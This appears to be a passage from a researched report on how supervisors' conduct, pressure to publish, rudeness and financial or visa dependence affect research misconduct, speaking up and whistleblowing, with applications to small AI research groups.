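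The agency adds that misconduct is never justified. People who admit to it have a motive to blame someone else, and the agency chose these statements for teaching. They show that fear of a PI can precede falsification, but not how often it does. There are too few public cases to estimate how often, since the agency reported two in 2025 and three in 2021, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025*.

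Surveys differ widely on how many junior researchers feel pressure over their results. In *A Survey on Data Reproducibility in Cancer Research*, Mobley, Linder and colleagues (2013) found that 31% of trainees at a large US cancer centre had felt pressure to prove a mentor's hypothesis when their data might not support it, and 19% had felt pressure to publish findings they doubted. In Wellcome's *What researchers think about research culture*, 23% of junior researchers and students had felt pressure from a supervisor to produce a particular result. But *Research Integrity Attitudes and Behaviors are Difficult to alter*, a study of Norwegian PhD candidates from 2010 to 2020, found that 1.5% reported pressure to commit severe misconduct and 2.1% reported pressure to present results misleadingly.

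The wording of the questions probably explains much of this difference. A supervisor who wants a hypothesis confirmed may only be asking for another experiment, but a demand to fabricate data is unmistakable. Only about 15% of the trainees at the cancer centre answered, so those under pressure may be overrepresented. The Norwegian surveys had relatively high response rates.

The best evidence from computing comes from Roy and Edwards (2023), *NSF Fellows’ perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity*. They surveyed 244 current and former NSF graduate fellows, 133 in computer science and engineering and the rest in civil and environmental engineering. 7% said they would engage in misconduct if an advisor pressured them to, and 36% did not know whether they would. Only one fellow said they would fabricate or falsify data to win funding or a publication, and 11%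 did not know.

Advisors therefore appear to have more influence than career rewards, but the question about advisors gave milder examples, such as throwing out "bad data" or publishing before being confident in the results. Roy and Edwards also found that 22% of fellows did not feel able to raise questions about wrongdoing in their own research group. Only 31% said they would report a researcher they suspected of misconduct, and 61% were unsure.

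When fellows explained why an advisor had been a poor role model, they most often cited mistreatment of students (79 mentions), followed by poor or unethical research practices (45). Roy and Edwards do not report whether the same advisors tended to do both. Such an overlap would be direct evidence of a link between abuse and bad research.

Bad work can also get through when a supervisor is too passive. *The role of senior researchers in promoting good science* (van den Hooff and Mežinska, 2025) describes a Dutch supervisor who objected to a postdoc's draft about vaccines and excess deaths and suggested leaving his own name off it, but remained a co-author when it was published. An integrity committee criticised him for gross negligence but did not conclude that he had violated scientific integrity. The essay also discusses deliberate abuse of rank and notes that the European code of conduct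 for research integrity counts "misusing seniority to encourage violations of research integrity" as misconduct.

A leader who frightens staff into producing and hiding bad work may attract no more complaints than a good one. Suppose a well-run group produces 10 flawed results and its members report 40% of them, so four are reported and six stay hidden. If a hostile leader doubles the number of flawed results and halves the reporting rate, there are still four reports, but 16 flawed results stay hidden. These numbers are invented, but they show why a funder or board cannot judge a group by counting complaints. Someone who falsified a result out of fear has another reason to keep quiet, since reporting it would mean admitting to misconduct.

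### Weak links in the largest surveys

Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, found little sign that researchers with worse supervisors admit to more bad research. They asked 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands about 11 questionable practices, such as citing selectively or leaving out a study's flaws. For each standard deviation more of responsible mentoring, researchers' average score for these practices was only 0.02 points lower on a seven-point scale. Researchers with more of this mentoring were no less likely to engage in at least one of the practices frequently, or to have fabricated or falsified data. Pressure to publish had a clearer link, as each standard deviation was associated with 22% higher odds of a frequent questionable practice.

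This is the strongest evidence against a link, but the estimate for fabrication and falsification is imprecise. The odds ratio is 1.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.59, so mentoring could still make a substantial difference in either direction. The questions also measured mentoring rather than abuse, so a kind but absent supervisor might score as badly as one who bullies students.

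Brooker and Allum (2024), in *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, came closer to measuring abuse of power. They analysed answers from 39,699 researchers, mostly in Europe, who rated how far their workplace was collegial and free of harmful publication pressure, power imbalances and conflict. Researchers who rated their workplace higher admitted to fewer questionable practices. Each standard deviation increase in the rating was associated with a decrease in questionable practices of about 0.12 standard deviations for early-career researchers and 0.06 for late-career researchers. The link was slightly stronger for temporary than for permanent staff. We would expect this pattern if dependence makes people more vulnerable to a bad environment, but the effects are small, and a single question covered both power and publication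 pressure.

Brooker and Allum found that only about 1% of the variation in questionable practices was between organisations. This doesn't rule out a large workplace effect, because they identified organisations by email domain. A university with hundreds of labs counted as one organisation, so large differences between its PIs would not show up. In an AI organisation of eight people, the group and the organisation are the same, and a bad leader affects everyone.

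Smaller studies tend to find stronger links. The review *Scientific misconduct, questionable research practices, and research climate* concludes that the research climate often explains self-reported misbehaviour better than career stage or discipline does. *Leaving academia*, a study of why people abandon PhDs, reports weak to moderate correlations between a poor climate and questionable practices in the same workplace. In studies like these, the same person usually rates both the climate and the research, so someone unhappy at work may rate both poorly.

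Experiments can avoid this problem by varying the supervisor's behaviour. *Supervisors' ethical leadership and graduate students' attitudes toward academic misconduct* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined a survey of 301 students in 60 academic teams at Chinese business schools with an experiment using written scenarios. In both studies, students were less accepting of misconduct when supervisors showed ethical leadership. The experiment supports a causal effect, but only on attitudes. A student who disapproves of misconduct may still go along with it when the supervisor asks for it.

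## Experiments and team studies on how leaders' behaviour affects speaking up

Experiments show that people question a leader's mistakes far less often when the leader has told them to keep quiet, and that teams may share less information after someone has been rude to them. Many juniors in these experiments also failed to challenge a superior who was plainly wrong, even when that superior was friendly. Most of the experiments used simulated medical emergencies, where researchers can script a senior doctor's behaviour and assign it at random, unlike in a survey.

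### Juniors facing a senior who is wrong

The clearest effect comes from *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), an experiment with 55 medical students. The students first learned on a simulator to burn tissue before cutting it, then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon told some of them "Your opinion is important" and others "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later the surgeon told every student to cut without burning. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group.

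With so few students, the true gap could be anywhere from about 30 to 75 percentage points, but even 30 points would be a large gap. The experiment had no neutral group, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from encouragement and how much from discouragement. The discouraging surgeon also told students outright to hold their questions, while many intimidating leaders silence people without telling them to be quiet.

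An experiment that varied the senior's general manner found a weaker effect. In *Power and conflict* (2015), 34 trainee anaesthetists handled a simulated airway emergency alongside a consultant who was secretly working with the researchers. The consultant was strict and exclusive with some trainees and open and inclusive with others, and gave each trainee four chances to challenge a clearly wrong decision. Raters scored how effectively the trainees did so. The median best score was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The difference was in the expected direction, and a trial this small could easily miss a moderate effect. But trainees in both groups challenged the consultant poorly, so an open manner was not enough to produce effective challenges.

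The medical students had just learned a simple rule and only had to object when the surgeon broke it, whereas the anaesthetists had to recognise a bad decision in the middle of a crisis and argue against it well.

People do not always object, even to a plain violation. *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013) describes an experiment in which a supervisor ordered a blood transfusion for a patient who had explicitly refused one on religious grounds. Most of the trainee anaesthetists complied. Most did not question the order, even when the researchers had set up a non-hierarchical team.

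Some juniors stay quiet because they assume the senior knows better. In *Facing hierarchy*, trainee obstetricians explained their reactions to a simulation in which a supervising physician endorsed a wrong decision. One reasoned that supervisors "have the clinical experience behind them". Another did not challenge the supervisor because "she's a staff" and the trainee was still in training. The supervisor was actually a more senior trainee whom the participants knew, so the role alone was enough to make them defer. Deferring to experience is often sensible, so this kind of silence is hard to distinguish from good judgement.

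Simulations may understate how often people stay silent at work, because the actors cannot write a bad reference or end anyone's contract, and they don't always seem intimidating. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, the actors playing physicians came across as dismissive rather than authoritative, and the staff running the sessions wondered whether this had made the actors easier to challenge.

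*Get Over It* analysed how 28 surgical trainees behaved when they witnessed simulated harassment during a practical examination. They mostly stayed passive, and often put off intervening or reassured the victim instead of confronting the harasser. Being examined may have made them more cautious, but junior staff in a research group are also assessed by the people they might need to confront.

### Rudeness and the flow of information

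Leaders can also miss information that nobody is deliberately withholding. *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (Riskin, Erez and colleagues, 2015) tested 24 teams from neonatal intensive care units in four Israeli hospitals. Each team of a doctor and two nurses treated a mannequin representing a premature baby with a dangerous bowel disease. Beforehand, the teams heard what seemed to be a live phone call from a visiting American expert. He told 13 randomly chosen teams that he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel" and, partway through the exercise, that staff like those he had seen in Israel "wouldn't last a week" in his department. He never criticised the teams' own work. The other 11 teams heard neutral comments.

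Three judges who did not know which teams had heard the insults rated each person from 1 to 5. Members of the insulted teams averaged 2.65 for diagnosis, compared with 3.18 in the other teams, and 2.77 for carrying out procedures, compared with 3.26. Both gaps are about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is fairly large given that the insults were only a few sentences from a stranger.

Riskin and colleagues also tested why performance fell. Insulted teams shared less information and asked one another for less help. Teams that shared less information tended to make worse diagnoses, and those that asked for less help tended to perform procedures worse. This pattern is plausible because a diagnosis requires people to pool what they have noticed, while a difficult procedure may need a second person.

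The evidence that rudeness acted through information-sharing and help-seeking is weaker than the evidence that it lowered performance. Riskin and colleagues assigned rudeness at random, but they could not assign information-sharing or help-seeking. The judges who scored performance also gave a single rating for each of these, and they may have given a team that looked competent high marks for everything. In their discussion, Riskin and colleagues write that rudeness explained 52% of the variation in diagnosis and 43% in procedures, but those figures come from a model that also includes information-sharing and help-seeking. Rudeness alone explained 10% and 11%. The simple comparisons of scores also treat the 72 participants as independent, although members of a team influence one another, so the differences are less certain than their p-values suggest.

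Later trials have had mixed results. The 2023 review *Kindness Isn't Just about Being Nice* describes an experiment by Katz and colleagues in which trainee anaesthetists had to recognise and treat hidden bleeding during a simulated operation. Of those working with a polite surgeon, 91% performed adequately, compared with 64% of those working with a rude one. The two groups rated their own performance about equally, so people may not notice how much rudeness affects them.

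*Interventions to Address Clinical Incivility in Nursing*, a 2025 review, summarises a trial by Johnson and colleagues with 58 nurses. A brief rude encounter made no significant difference to their overall resuscitation or teamwork scores, but 66% of the teams exposed to rudeness gave two shocks, a major breach of protocol, and none of the other teams did. With two to four nurses per team, there were at most 29 teams, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

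These three trials bear on a stage before anyone challenges a leader, when one person has seen an odd result and another knows why it matters. If an AI group stops sharing such details, it may never form a concern that anyone could report. None of the trials tested whether people would tell a leader that he was wrong. Riskin and colleagues suspect that rudeness from a colleague would do more harm than rudeness from a visitor, but their experiment did not test this.

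### Leaders who feel powerful

Three experiments in *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) suggest that a leader who feels powerful can silence a team just by talking too much, but doubts about the data make them weak evidence. After an investigation, Harvard asked journals to retract three other papers that Francesca Gino had co-authored and to amend the notice on a fourth, which had already been retracted. Gino denies wrongdoing. Some of her co-authors set up a project, Many Co-Authors, that asked her collaborators which studies she had helped collect data for. It lists her as involved in all three experiments. That does not show that anything is wrong with the data, but the results need independent confirmation.

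In the first experiment, 20 student teams simulated an expedition up Mount Everest. The day before, half the leaders wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone, to make them feel powerful. According to their teammates, these leaders talked 33% of the time, while the other leaders talked 19% of the time. Their teams also rated them as less open and achieved 59% of their goals, compared with 76% for the other teams.

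In the second experiment, 48 teams of three tried to solve a murder mystery. Each member held clues the others lacked, so a team was unlikely to find the culprit unless its members shared what they knew. One member of each team wrote about either having power or shopping for groceries. When this person wore a badge saying "LEADER", 25% of teams found the culprit if the person had written about power, compared with 75% if the person had written about groceries. Without the badge, the writing exercise made no significant difference. Tost and colleagues concluded that teammates give way to a domineering person only when that person has formal authority.

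The third experiment, with 38 teams choosing a finance chief, tested whether leaders would dominate the discussion less if the instructions reminded them that every member had something unique to contribute. Without the reminder, leaders who had written about power talked for 35% of the time, compared with 24% for other leaders. With the reminder, the figures were 28% and 26%.

The difference in talking time in the first experiment is almost three standard deviations, which is surprisingly large for a short writing exercise done the day before. The explanation is still plausible. A confident founder who fills every meeting could keep a team from pooling what it knows without threatening anybody. If the results hold up, such a founder could also address the problem with fairly little effort.

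### Unspoken rules in ordinary workplaces

Unlike simulations, studies of ordinary workplaces cover months or years of working together, but they are worse at showing cause. Edmondson's 1999 study examined 51 teams in a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to seek feedback and discuss their errors, and teams that did so got higher performance ratings from people outside the team. Teams whose leaders coached and supported them tended to feel safer.

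Having people outside the teams rate performance is a strength, because a cheerful team could not inflate its own score. But the study covered only one company, and Edmondson did not assign leaders to teams. Success may make members feel safe and make it easier for a leader to be supportive.

People also bring beliefs about bosses with them from earlier jobs. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large technology company and later surveys to study the unspoken rules that employees follow. They identified five:

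- Criticising a process or plan will offend the boss, who probably created it or feels attached to it.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages a career.

Employees who held these beliefs more strongly were silent more often, even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other influences on silence. A new leader who welcomes criticism may therefore hear little of it at first, because staff still follow rules they learned under someone else.

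The rule about solid data could do particular harm in AI safety. A researcher who has seen a model behave strangely twice has neither solid data nor a solution, and may need the leader's permission to run the tests that would provide either. The first rule would also be hard to avoid in a small group, where the founder actually designed most of the work.

### Abusive supervision and silence

In research on abusive supervision, employees with hostile bosses tend to say they stay silent more often. *Et tu Brute?*, a 2024 study of employees' silence, cites a meta-analysis in which abusive supervision, authoritarian leadership and low trust in the leader were among the important predictors of silence. The meta-analysis also links silence to low psychological safety and to personality traits such as neuroticism.

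Even with a solid correlation between abuse and silence, many employees with abusive bosses would speak up, and many with decent bosses would stay silent. If the correlation were 0.3 and both measures were normally distributed, about 60% of the employees who reported more abuse than average would also be more silent than average, compared with 40% of the remaining employees.

As in the surveys about bad research, an unhappy employee may report both a worse supervisor and more silence. A supervisor may also become hostile towards employees who don't mention problems until it is too late. Experiments cannot easily test whether abuse causes silence, because no ethics committee would let researchers assign people to months of abuse.

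Researchers have proposed several ways that abuse leads to silence. *Abusive Supervision and Employee’s Creative Performance* distinguishes defensive silence, when people fear criticism or damage to their reputation, from resigned silence, when they have given up on making a difference. In the simple model of speaking up, defensive silence corresponds to a high chance of retaliation, and resigned silence to a low chance that anyone will heed the concern. *Linking Abusive Supervision to Promotive and Prohibitive Voice Behavior* argues that persistent hostility leads employees to expect their suggestions to fail, while an occasional outburst probably has little effect. Prohibitive voice, which means warning about harmful practices, is closer to safety reporting than promotive voice, which means suggesting improvements.

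Abuse may also silence employees by exhausting them. Xu, Loi and Lam (2015), in *The Bad Boss Takes It All*, found that emotional exhaustion helped explain the link between abuse and silence. The link was stronger among employees who otherwise had a close relationship with their supervisor. A small AI group whose members are friends may therefore be no better protected than a more formal workplace.

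Abuse can affect colleagues who only witness it. *An Eye for an Eye?* examines silence among the coworkers of abused employees and treats workplace anxiety as the link between the abuse and their silence. This resembles a chilling effect, except that the abused employee need not have complained before the supervisor turned hostile.

People who think speaking up is futile are less likely to do it, even where nobody has described their boss as abusive. The American Medical Association's *To err is human. To speak up?* reports on a survey in which trainee doctors were more likely to speak up if they believed their concerns would lead to meaningful change. They were also less likely to speak up about unprofessional behaviour than about an ordinary threat to patient safety, even when they thought the behaviour could do serious harm. How often people stay silent about a leader's conduct is therefore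 a poor measure of how often they stay silent about problems in the work, and may well overstate it.

### Training people to challenge their seniors

*Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016) found that a 50-minute workshop on speaking up made no significant difference to how anaesthetists responded to any of three problems in a simulated operation. Training should have helped if they simply lacked the skill to object. The study randomly assigned 71 fully qualified anaesthetists in Boston to attend the workshop either before the operation (35 people) or after it (36 people). A surgeon caused one of the problems, a nurse another and a fellow anaesthetist the third.

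In discussions afterwards, the hurdles the anaesthetists mentioned most often were uncertainty about the problem, stereotypes about others on the team, familiarity with the person, respect for that person's experience, and expected repercussions. Fear was therefore only one of several obstacles. They also named familiarity as something that made speaking up easier, so knowing a colleague well can help or hinder.

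More specific training has done better. In *Challenging authority during an emergency*, Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017) found that trainee anaesthetists who had learned ways to challenge a supervisor's decision performed better in a simulated emergency than those who had received only general teamwork training. The trainees may have had more to learn than the experienced doctors in Boston, and coaching in particular phrases may be more useful than a general discussion. Neither trial shows what happens when a trained employee challenges a real boss who can punish them.

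### From operating theatres to AI research

The strongest experiments involve short tasks, clinical teams and errors planted by the researchers. An AI researcher seldom meets a problem as clear as a transfusion given to a patient who has refused it. She may suspect that a benchmark is contaminated or that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and competent colleagues may disagree for months. *Young surgeons on speaking up* (2016), an interview study of 18 surgical trainees, found that the quality of the evidence and the risk of harm influenced whether they voiced a concern. Most phrased their concerns as questions. A leader can easily dismiss a question such as "Did we check for contamination?" by answering "Yes", even if the check was poor.

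Ambiguity probably makes silence easier, because a researcher can tell herself that she is waiting for better evidence. But slow work also gives her more than one chance to speak, and time to repeat a test or find an ally. If she had an independent 10% chance of raising a concern at each weekly meeting, she would have a 65% chance of raising it within ten weeks (1 − 0.9^10). The meetings are unlikely to be independent, though. A researcher who held back in the first week may find it harder to speak in the fifth because, unlike the doctors in the simulations, she would have to explain why she had said nothing while the group built on the result.

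Most simulations lasted minutes and involved a senior whom the participants would not have to work for. In a small AI group, the same founder may judge a researcher's work every week and decide whether to renew her contract. Because participants had little to lose, the experiments provide more evidence about deference and the effect of a leader's manner than about fear of losing a livelihood.

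## Pay, dependence and the cost of reporting

People report dangers at work more often when losing their job would cost them less. The best evidence comes from economists' studies of US states that changed their unemployment benefits. For research staff, salary probably matters less than how much else depends on one employer.

### Unemployment benefits and safety complaints

In *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, Heese and Perez-Cavazos (2021) asked whether employees complain more to the US workplace safety regulator after a large rise in unemployment benefits. Benefits replace part of the wages a dismissed employee loses, so higher benefits make retaliation less costly for the employee, but they should not affect whether employees notice hazards such as an unguarded machine.

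Natural experiments of this kind compare changes over time. Comparing generous states with less generous ones at a single point in time would prove little, because the states also differ in their industries, unions and much else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complaints rise from 100 to 115 in a state that raises its benefits, and from 100 to 105 over the same period in states that do not. Complaints would probably have risen by 5 anyway, which leaves a rise of 10 to attribute to the higher benefits. The method fails if something else, such as a local safety campaign, changed at the same time in the states that raised benefits.

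Heese and Perez-Cavazos found that complaints about individual workplaces increased after benefits rose. Violations and penalties also increased, which we would not expect if the extra complaints were mostly false. According to a seminar abstract for the same study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, the researchers also ruled out the possibility that higher benefits had led to more misconduct.

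Higher benefits increased complaints mostly in firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. This supports the idea that fear of losing their jobs had kept employees from complaining. If higher benefits had encouraged complaints for some other reason, complaints should have risen in well-run firms too. A small AI group with no HR department is probably more like the firms where the effect was strong.

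The seminar abstract also estimates that a law which completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers observed higher benefits, not complete protection. If the estimate is right, fear of dismissal would explain a good deal of silence, but people may also keep quiet for many reasons that no benefit would remove.

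North Carolina, by contrast, cut its benefits after the 2008 recession, lowering the most a dismissed worker could claim from about $14,000 to $7,000. Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why Is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, examined sexual harassment charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. After the cut, the share of North Carolina's charges that the agency recorded as having merit rose by 7 percentage points, or more than 30%, relative to other states.

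Dahl and Knepper argue that a rise in the share of harassment charges with merit means more victims were keeping quiet. Suppose ten people experience harassment of severity 1 to 10, one at each level, and the agency finds merit in cases of severity 8 or more. If everyone at level 5 or above files a charge, three of the six charges have merit, or 50%. If fear of unemployment stops the people at levels 5 and 6 from filing, three of the remaining four charges have merit, or 75%.

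This reasoning assumes that the harassment stayed the same. The share would also rise if managers behaved worse once they knew that staff could not afford to leave. Either way, the victims were in a weaker position. Dahl and Knepper found the same pattern, though much smaller, when jobs were scarce. Each extra percentage point of unemployment raised the probability that a charge had merit by 0.5–0.7%. The effect was larger in workplaces with more male managers.

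Few people file charges with the agency, even when the economy is strong. Dahl and Knepper estimate that each year at least one in 28 US workers is sexually harassed and one in 11,000 files a charge, or roughly one charge for every 390 people harassed.

Unemployment benefits are a limited guide to AI research because they replace only wages, not a lost reference or the right to stay in the country. In the United States they also generally cover only employees, so a fellow on a stipend or a self-employed contractor may get nothing.

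### What happened to people who reported

Employees expose a large share of corporate fraud and often suffer professionally for it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007; final version published in 2010) found that employees exposed 19% of the frauds in its sample, compared with 16% for industry regulators and 14% for the media. A later manuscript of the study, *Who Blows the Whistle*, examines 27 cases of employee whistleblowing. Ten of the whistleblowers concealed their identity. Of the other 17, 82% lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Many said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town.

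Journalists who exposed fraud did much better. Three-quarters put their names to their stories, and on average their careers then went better than those of comparable colleagues. Both groups revealed the same kind of wrongdoing, but the journalists did not work for the companies they exposed.

Seventeen people are too few for a precise estimate, and the order of events is sometimes unclear. In 29% of the cases with a named employee, there was also a lawsuit over wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the employer in these cases had fired the employee for raising the problem internally or the employee had exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired.

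In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tracked up to 1,168 whistleblowers and found milder long-term effects. The whistleblowers had sued under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private citizens sue companies they accuse of defrauding the government. In their lawsuits, more than a third said their employer had fired them, about 16% described harassment and 10% described threats. Only 21% described no retaliation. Most said the company had ignored the problem, and 6% said it had opened an internal investigation.

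Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a networking site, the average person found work within about a year, and 52% moved to a job that was as good or better. But people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a public profile. Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers with similar employees of the same firms, and found that the whistleblowers' income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower (about $5,500 to $6,500 a year) one, five and ten years later. They estimated each person's income from the median in their neighbourhood, so someone who lost half their salary but stayed in the same house would show no loss. The true fall could be larger.

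Retaliation seems less common after ordinary complaints. In a 2023 global survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 46% of people who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, the same share as in 2020 (Jaeger, JD Supra). The Institute of Business Ethics surveyed over 12,000 working adults in 16 countries for *Ethics at Work 2024* (2024). Among the British respondents who had raised a concern, 29% said they had faced retaliation or some other disadvantage, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported*.

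| Source | Who reported | Described retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Blows the Whistle* | 17 named employees who exposed corporate fraud | 82% |
| Dey and colleagues | Employees who sued over fraud against the US government | 79% |
| Dahl and Knepper | US workers who filed sexual harassment charges | over 63% |
| Jaeger | Employees worldwide who reported any misconduct | 46% |
| Portfolio Adviser | British employees who raised a concern | 29% |

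The rates fall as the reports become more routine, probably because employers have more to fear from a lawsuit than from a remark to a manager, and because employees who have already lost their jobs have more reason to sue. The last figure is also imprecise. It is based on only about 120 people if 25% of the British workers surveyed knew of misconduct, which was the average across all the countries surveyed. Still, the chance of retaliation for an ordinary internal complaint is probably nearer 30–50% than the 57–67% that Beri and Baker found among famous whistleblowers. But those who kept quiet may have faced a higher risk than those who reported.

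In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) combined 26 samples totalling 18,781 people and concluded that the workplace situation might be the best predictor of who suffers retaliation. They also found that personal traits, workplace conditions and the nature of the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report than to whether they did. Studies that rely on hypothetical cases may therefore exaggerate how much any one factor matters. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, observes that researchers had done little since 2005 to find out how well intentions predict reporting.

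### Rewards for whistleblowers

Rewards can offset some of these losses. Under the False Claims Act, a successful whistleblower receives between 15% and 30% of the money that the government recovers. Dyck and colleagues compared healthcare, where rewards are available because the government is a major customer, with other industries. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in firms. A smaller share of lawsuits were weak in healthcare than elsewhere, so the rewards do not seem to have attracted many baseless claims.

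Dey and colleagues had a better test. In three decisions at different times, US appeals courts strengthened whistleblowers' bargaining position or raised the sums they could win. Each decision applied only to courts in one region, which allowed the same sort of comparison as the study of unemployment benefits. Courts in the affected regions received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case and joined a larger share of cases, and more cases ended in a settlement. The rise in settlements suggests that the additional lawsuits had substance. The longer investigations are weaker evidence of this, because they could just mean that the cases were more confusing. Whistleblowers were no less likely to have raised the problem inside the company first.

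The average whistleblower could expect about $140,000, which would cover more than 20 years of lost income if the loss is really $6,500 a year. Some win millions and others nothing, so the average is a poor guide to any one person's prospects. Three of the whistleblowers in the study by Dyck and colleagues received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but they waited five to ten years, which someone with no savings may not be able to do.

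Other research is less favourable to rewards and protection. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes work by Ronghuo Zheng suggesting that very large payouts can discourage internal communication and so delay a solution, or reduce reports to outsiders. In a laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) found that protecting whistleblowers increased reporting but also led to unfounded claims, which made prosecutors less inclined to investigate. The real complaints and lawsuits above showed no such problem, perhaps because a real complaint takes time and exposes the complainant. Chicago Booth Review's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* covers a study in which moral concerns were a key motive and organisational factors mattered less than people had predicted.

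The simple model of speaking up helps to show when a reward would work. If the speaker receives a reward R only when someone acts on the concern, the condition becomes

p × (V + R) > q × L

With the earlier values (p = 0.4, V = 10, q = 0.5), a person who stands to lose 12 stays silent. They would report if the reward were more than 5 or the loss were below 8. But if the chance of being heeded falls to 0.1, the reward has to exceed 50, so rewards are a very expensive way to get reports from people who think nobody will act on them.

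In the Institute of Business Ethics survey, fear for one's job and doubt that the organisation would act were equally common reasons for not reporting, at 34% each (*Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation*, 2024). Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees are also often unsure whether a regulator would investigate a tip, and that regulators increasingly issue press releases about whistleblowers' role in enforcement.

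Rewards of this kind would rarely help AI staff. They come from money a government recovers, and there is usually none to recover when a research group hides a failed safety test.

### More internal reports, fewer lawsuits

Employers may benefit from hearing more complaints. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies whose use of their internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 9.1% less in settlements, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. The link was stronger over three years.

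Stubben and Welch argue that a large number of reports often means managers are trying to catch problems early, not that the company has more problems. Their measure of reporting system use included how often managers followed up, so it combines employees' willingness to speak with managers' willingness to act. Well-run companies may also have more reports and fewer lawsuits for the same reasons. In a group of eight, one or two complaints a year would be too few to show a trend, and how the leader responded to each would be more informative.

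### Insecure research jobs

Research jobs can create dependence even when the salary is adequate. *The systemic marginalisation of long-term casualised researchers in UK higher education* (Menard, 2025) reports a survey, conducted in June and July 2022, of 179 researchers who had spent at least eight years on insecure contracts. Nearly all worked at research-intensive universities. Because they volunteered, the survey's percentages may not hold for similar researchers elsewhere. Menard is also a long-term casualised researcher and says this may influence her perspective.

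Of the respondents, 42 had experienced bullying or harassment, mainly by principal investigators (PIs). Half of them reported it, a higher rate than in most surveys of academics, but only one was satisfied with the outcome. Menard adds that all but one of those affected either stayed silent or kept working with the person responsible. One participant said that when the relationship with a PI breaks down, "there is not anyone else official to talk to".

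Fifty-three percent of respondents had contracts that were called open-ended but ended on a review date unless new project money arrived. A PI can get rid of such a researcher by leaving her out of the next grant application, which she may have written herself. Of the 149 respondents who had contributed to a proposal, 54% considered themselves a main author but were not named as an investigator on the grant. The most common reason they gave was that funders require the grant holder to have a job that outlasts the project.

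Project funding can also discourage honest scientific criticism, even when no supervisor makes a threat. One participant complained of "a lack of ability to cut projects that clearly have significant obstacles". A researcher who argues that her project should stop may lose her contract if it does. An AI researcher whose grant pays her to develop a safety method is in the same position if she begins to suspect that the method doesn't work.

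In a short fellowship, most of what a researcher could lose lies in the future. Someone who has to leave a 12-week fellowship after week ten loses only two weeks' stipend, but her mentor's reference may decide whether she has a job for the next year. Raising the stipend would help her save, though she would still need the reference.

If a visa is tied to one employer, losing the job can mean leaving the country, and neither savings nor unemployment benefits can prevent that. The nearest evidence comes from US immigration enforcement. Grittner and Johnson, in *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, found that a federal enforcement programme made Hispanic workers less willing to complain about poor working conditions, and that injuries then increased. Unlike many of those workers, most AI researchers on work visas have legal status, and they are better paid and have more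 options, so the effect on them may well be weaker. But the study links fear of having to leave a country to both silence and injury, while most research on silence measures only what people say in surveys.

### When low pay is exploitative

Pay is exploitative when an employer takes advantage of someone's dependence to keep them on terms they would refuse if they had a real choice. Low pay does not always meet this definition. For example, a graduate might accept a small stipend for three months to learn a new field, knowing exactly what she will receive. She is badly paid but not exploited, because she has other offers and can leave.

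Broken promises can make a researcher dependent on a founder. Suppose he offers her six months at a low salary, followed by a raise and co-authorship, and keeps postponing both. By the time she realises they may never come, she has turned down other jobs and put months of work into a paper he controls, so she has a strong reason not to annoy him. A founder who runs out of money and promptly says so has also broken a promise, but he has let her reconsider whether to stay.

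A low salary can also become exploitative without any broken promise if the researcher has no realistic way to leave. A wage that is a minor inconvenience for a local researcher with savings may trap a colleague whose visa ends with the job. It becomes exploitative when the employer knows the colleague can't easily leave and takes advantage of that, for instance by demanding unpaid extra work that the local researcher would refuse.

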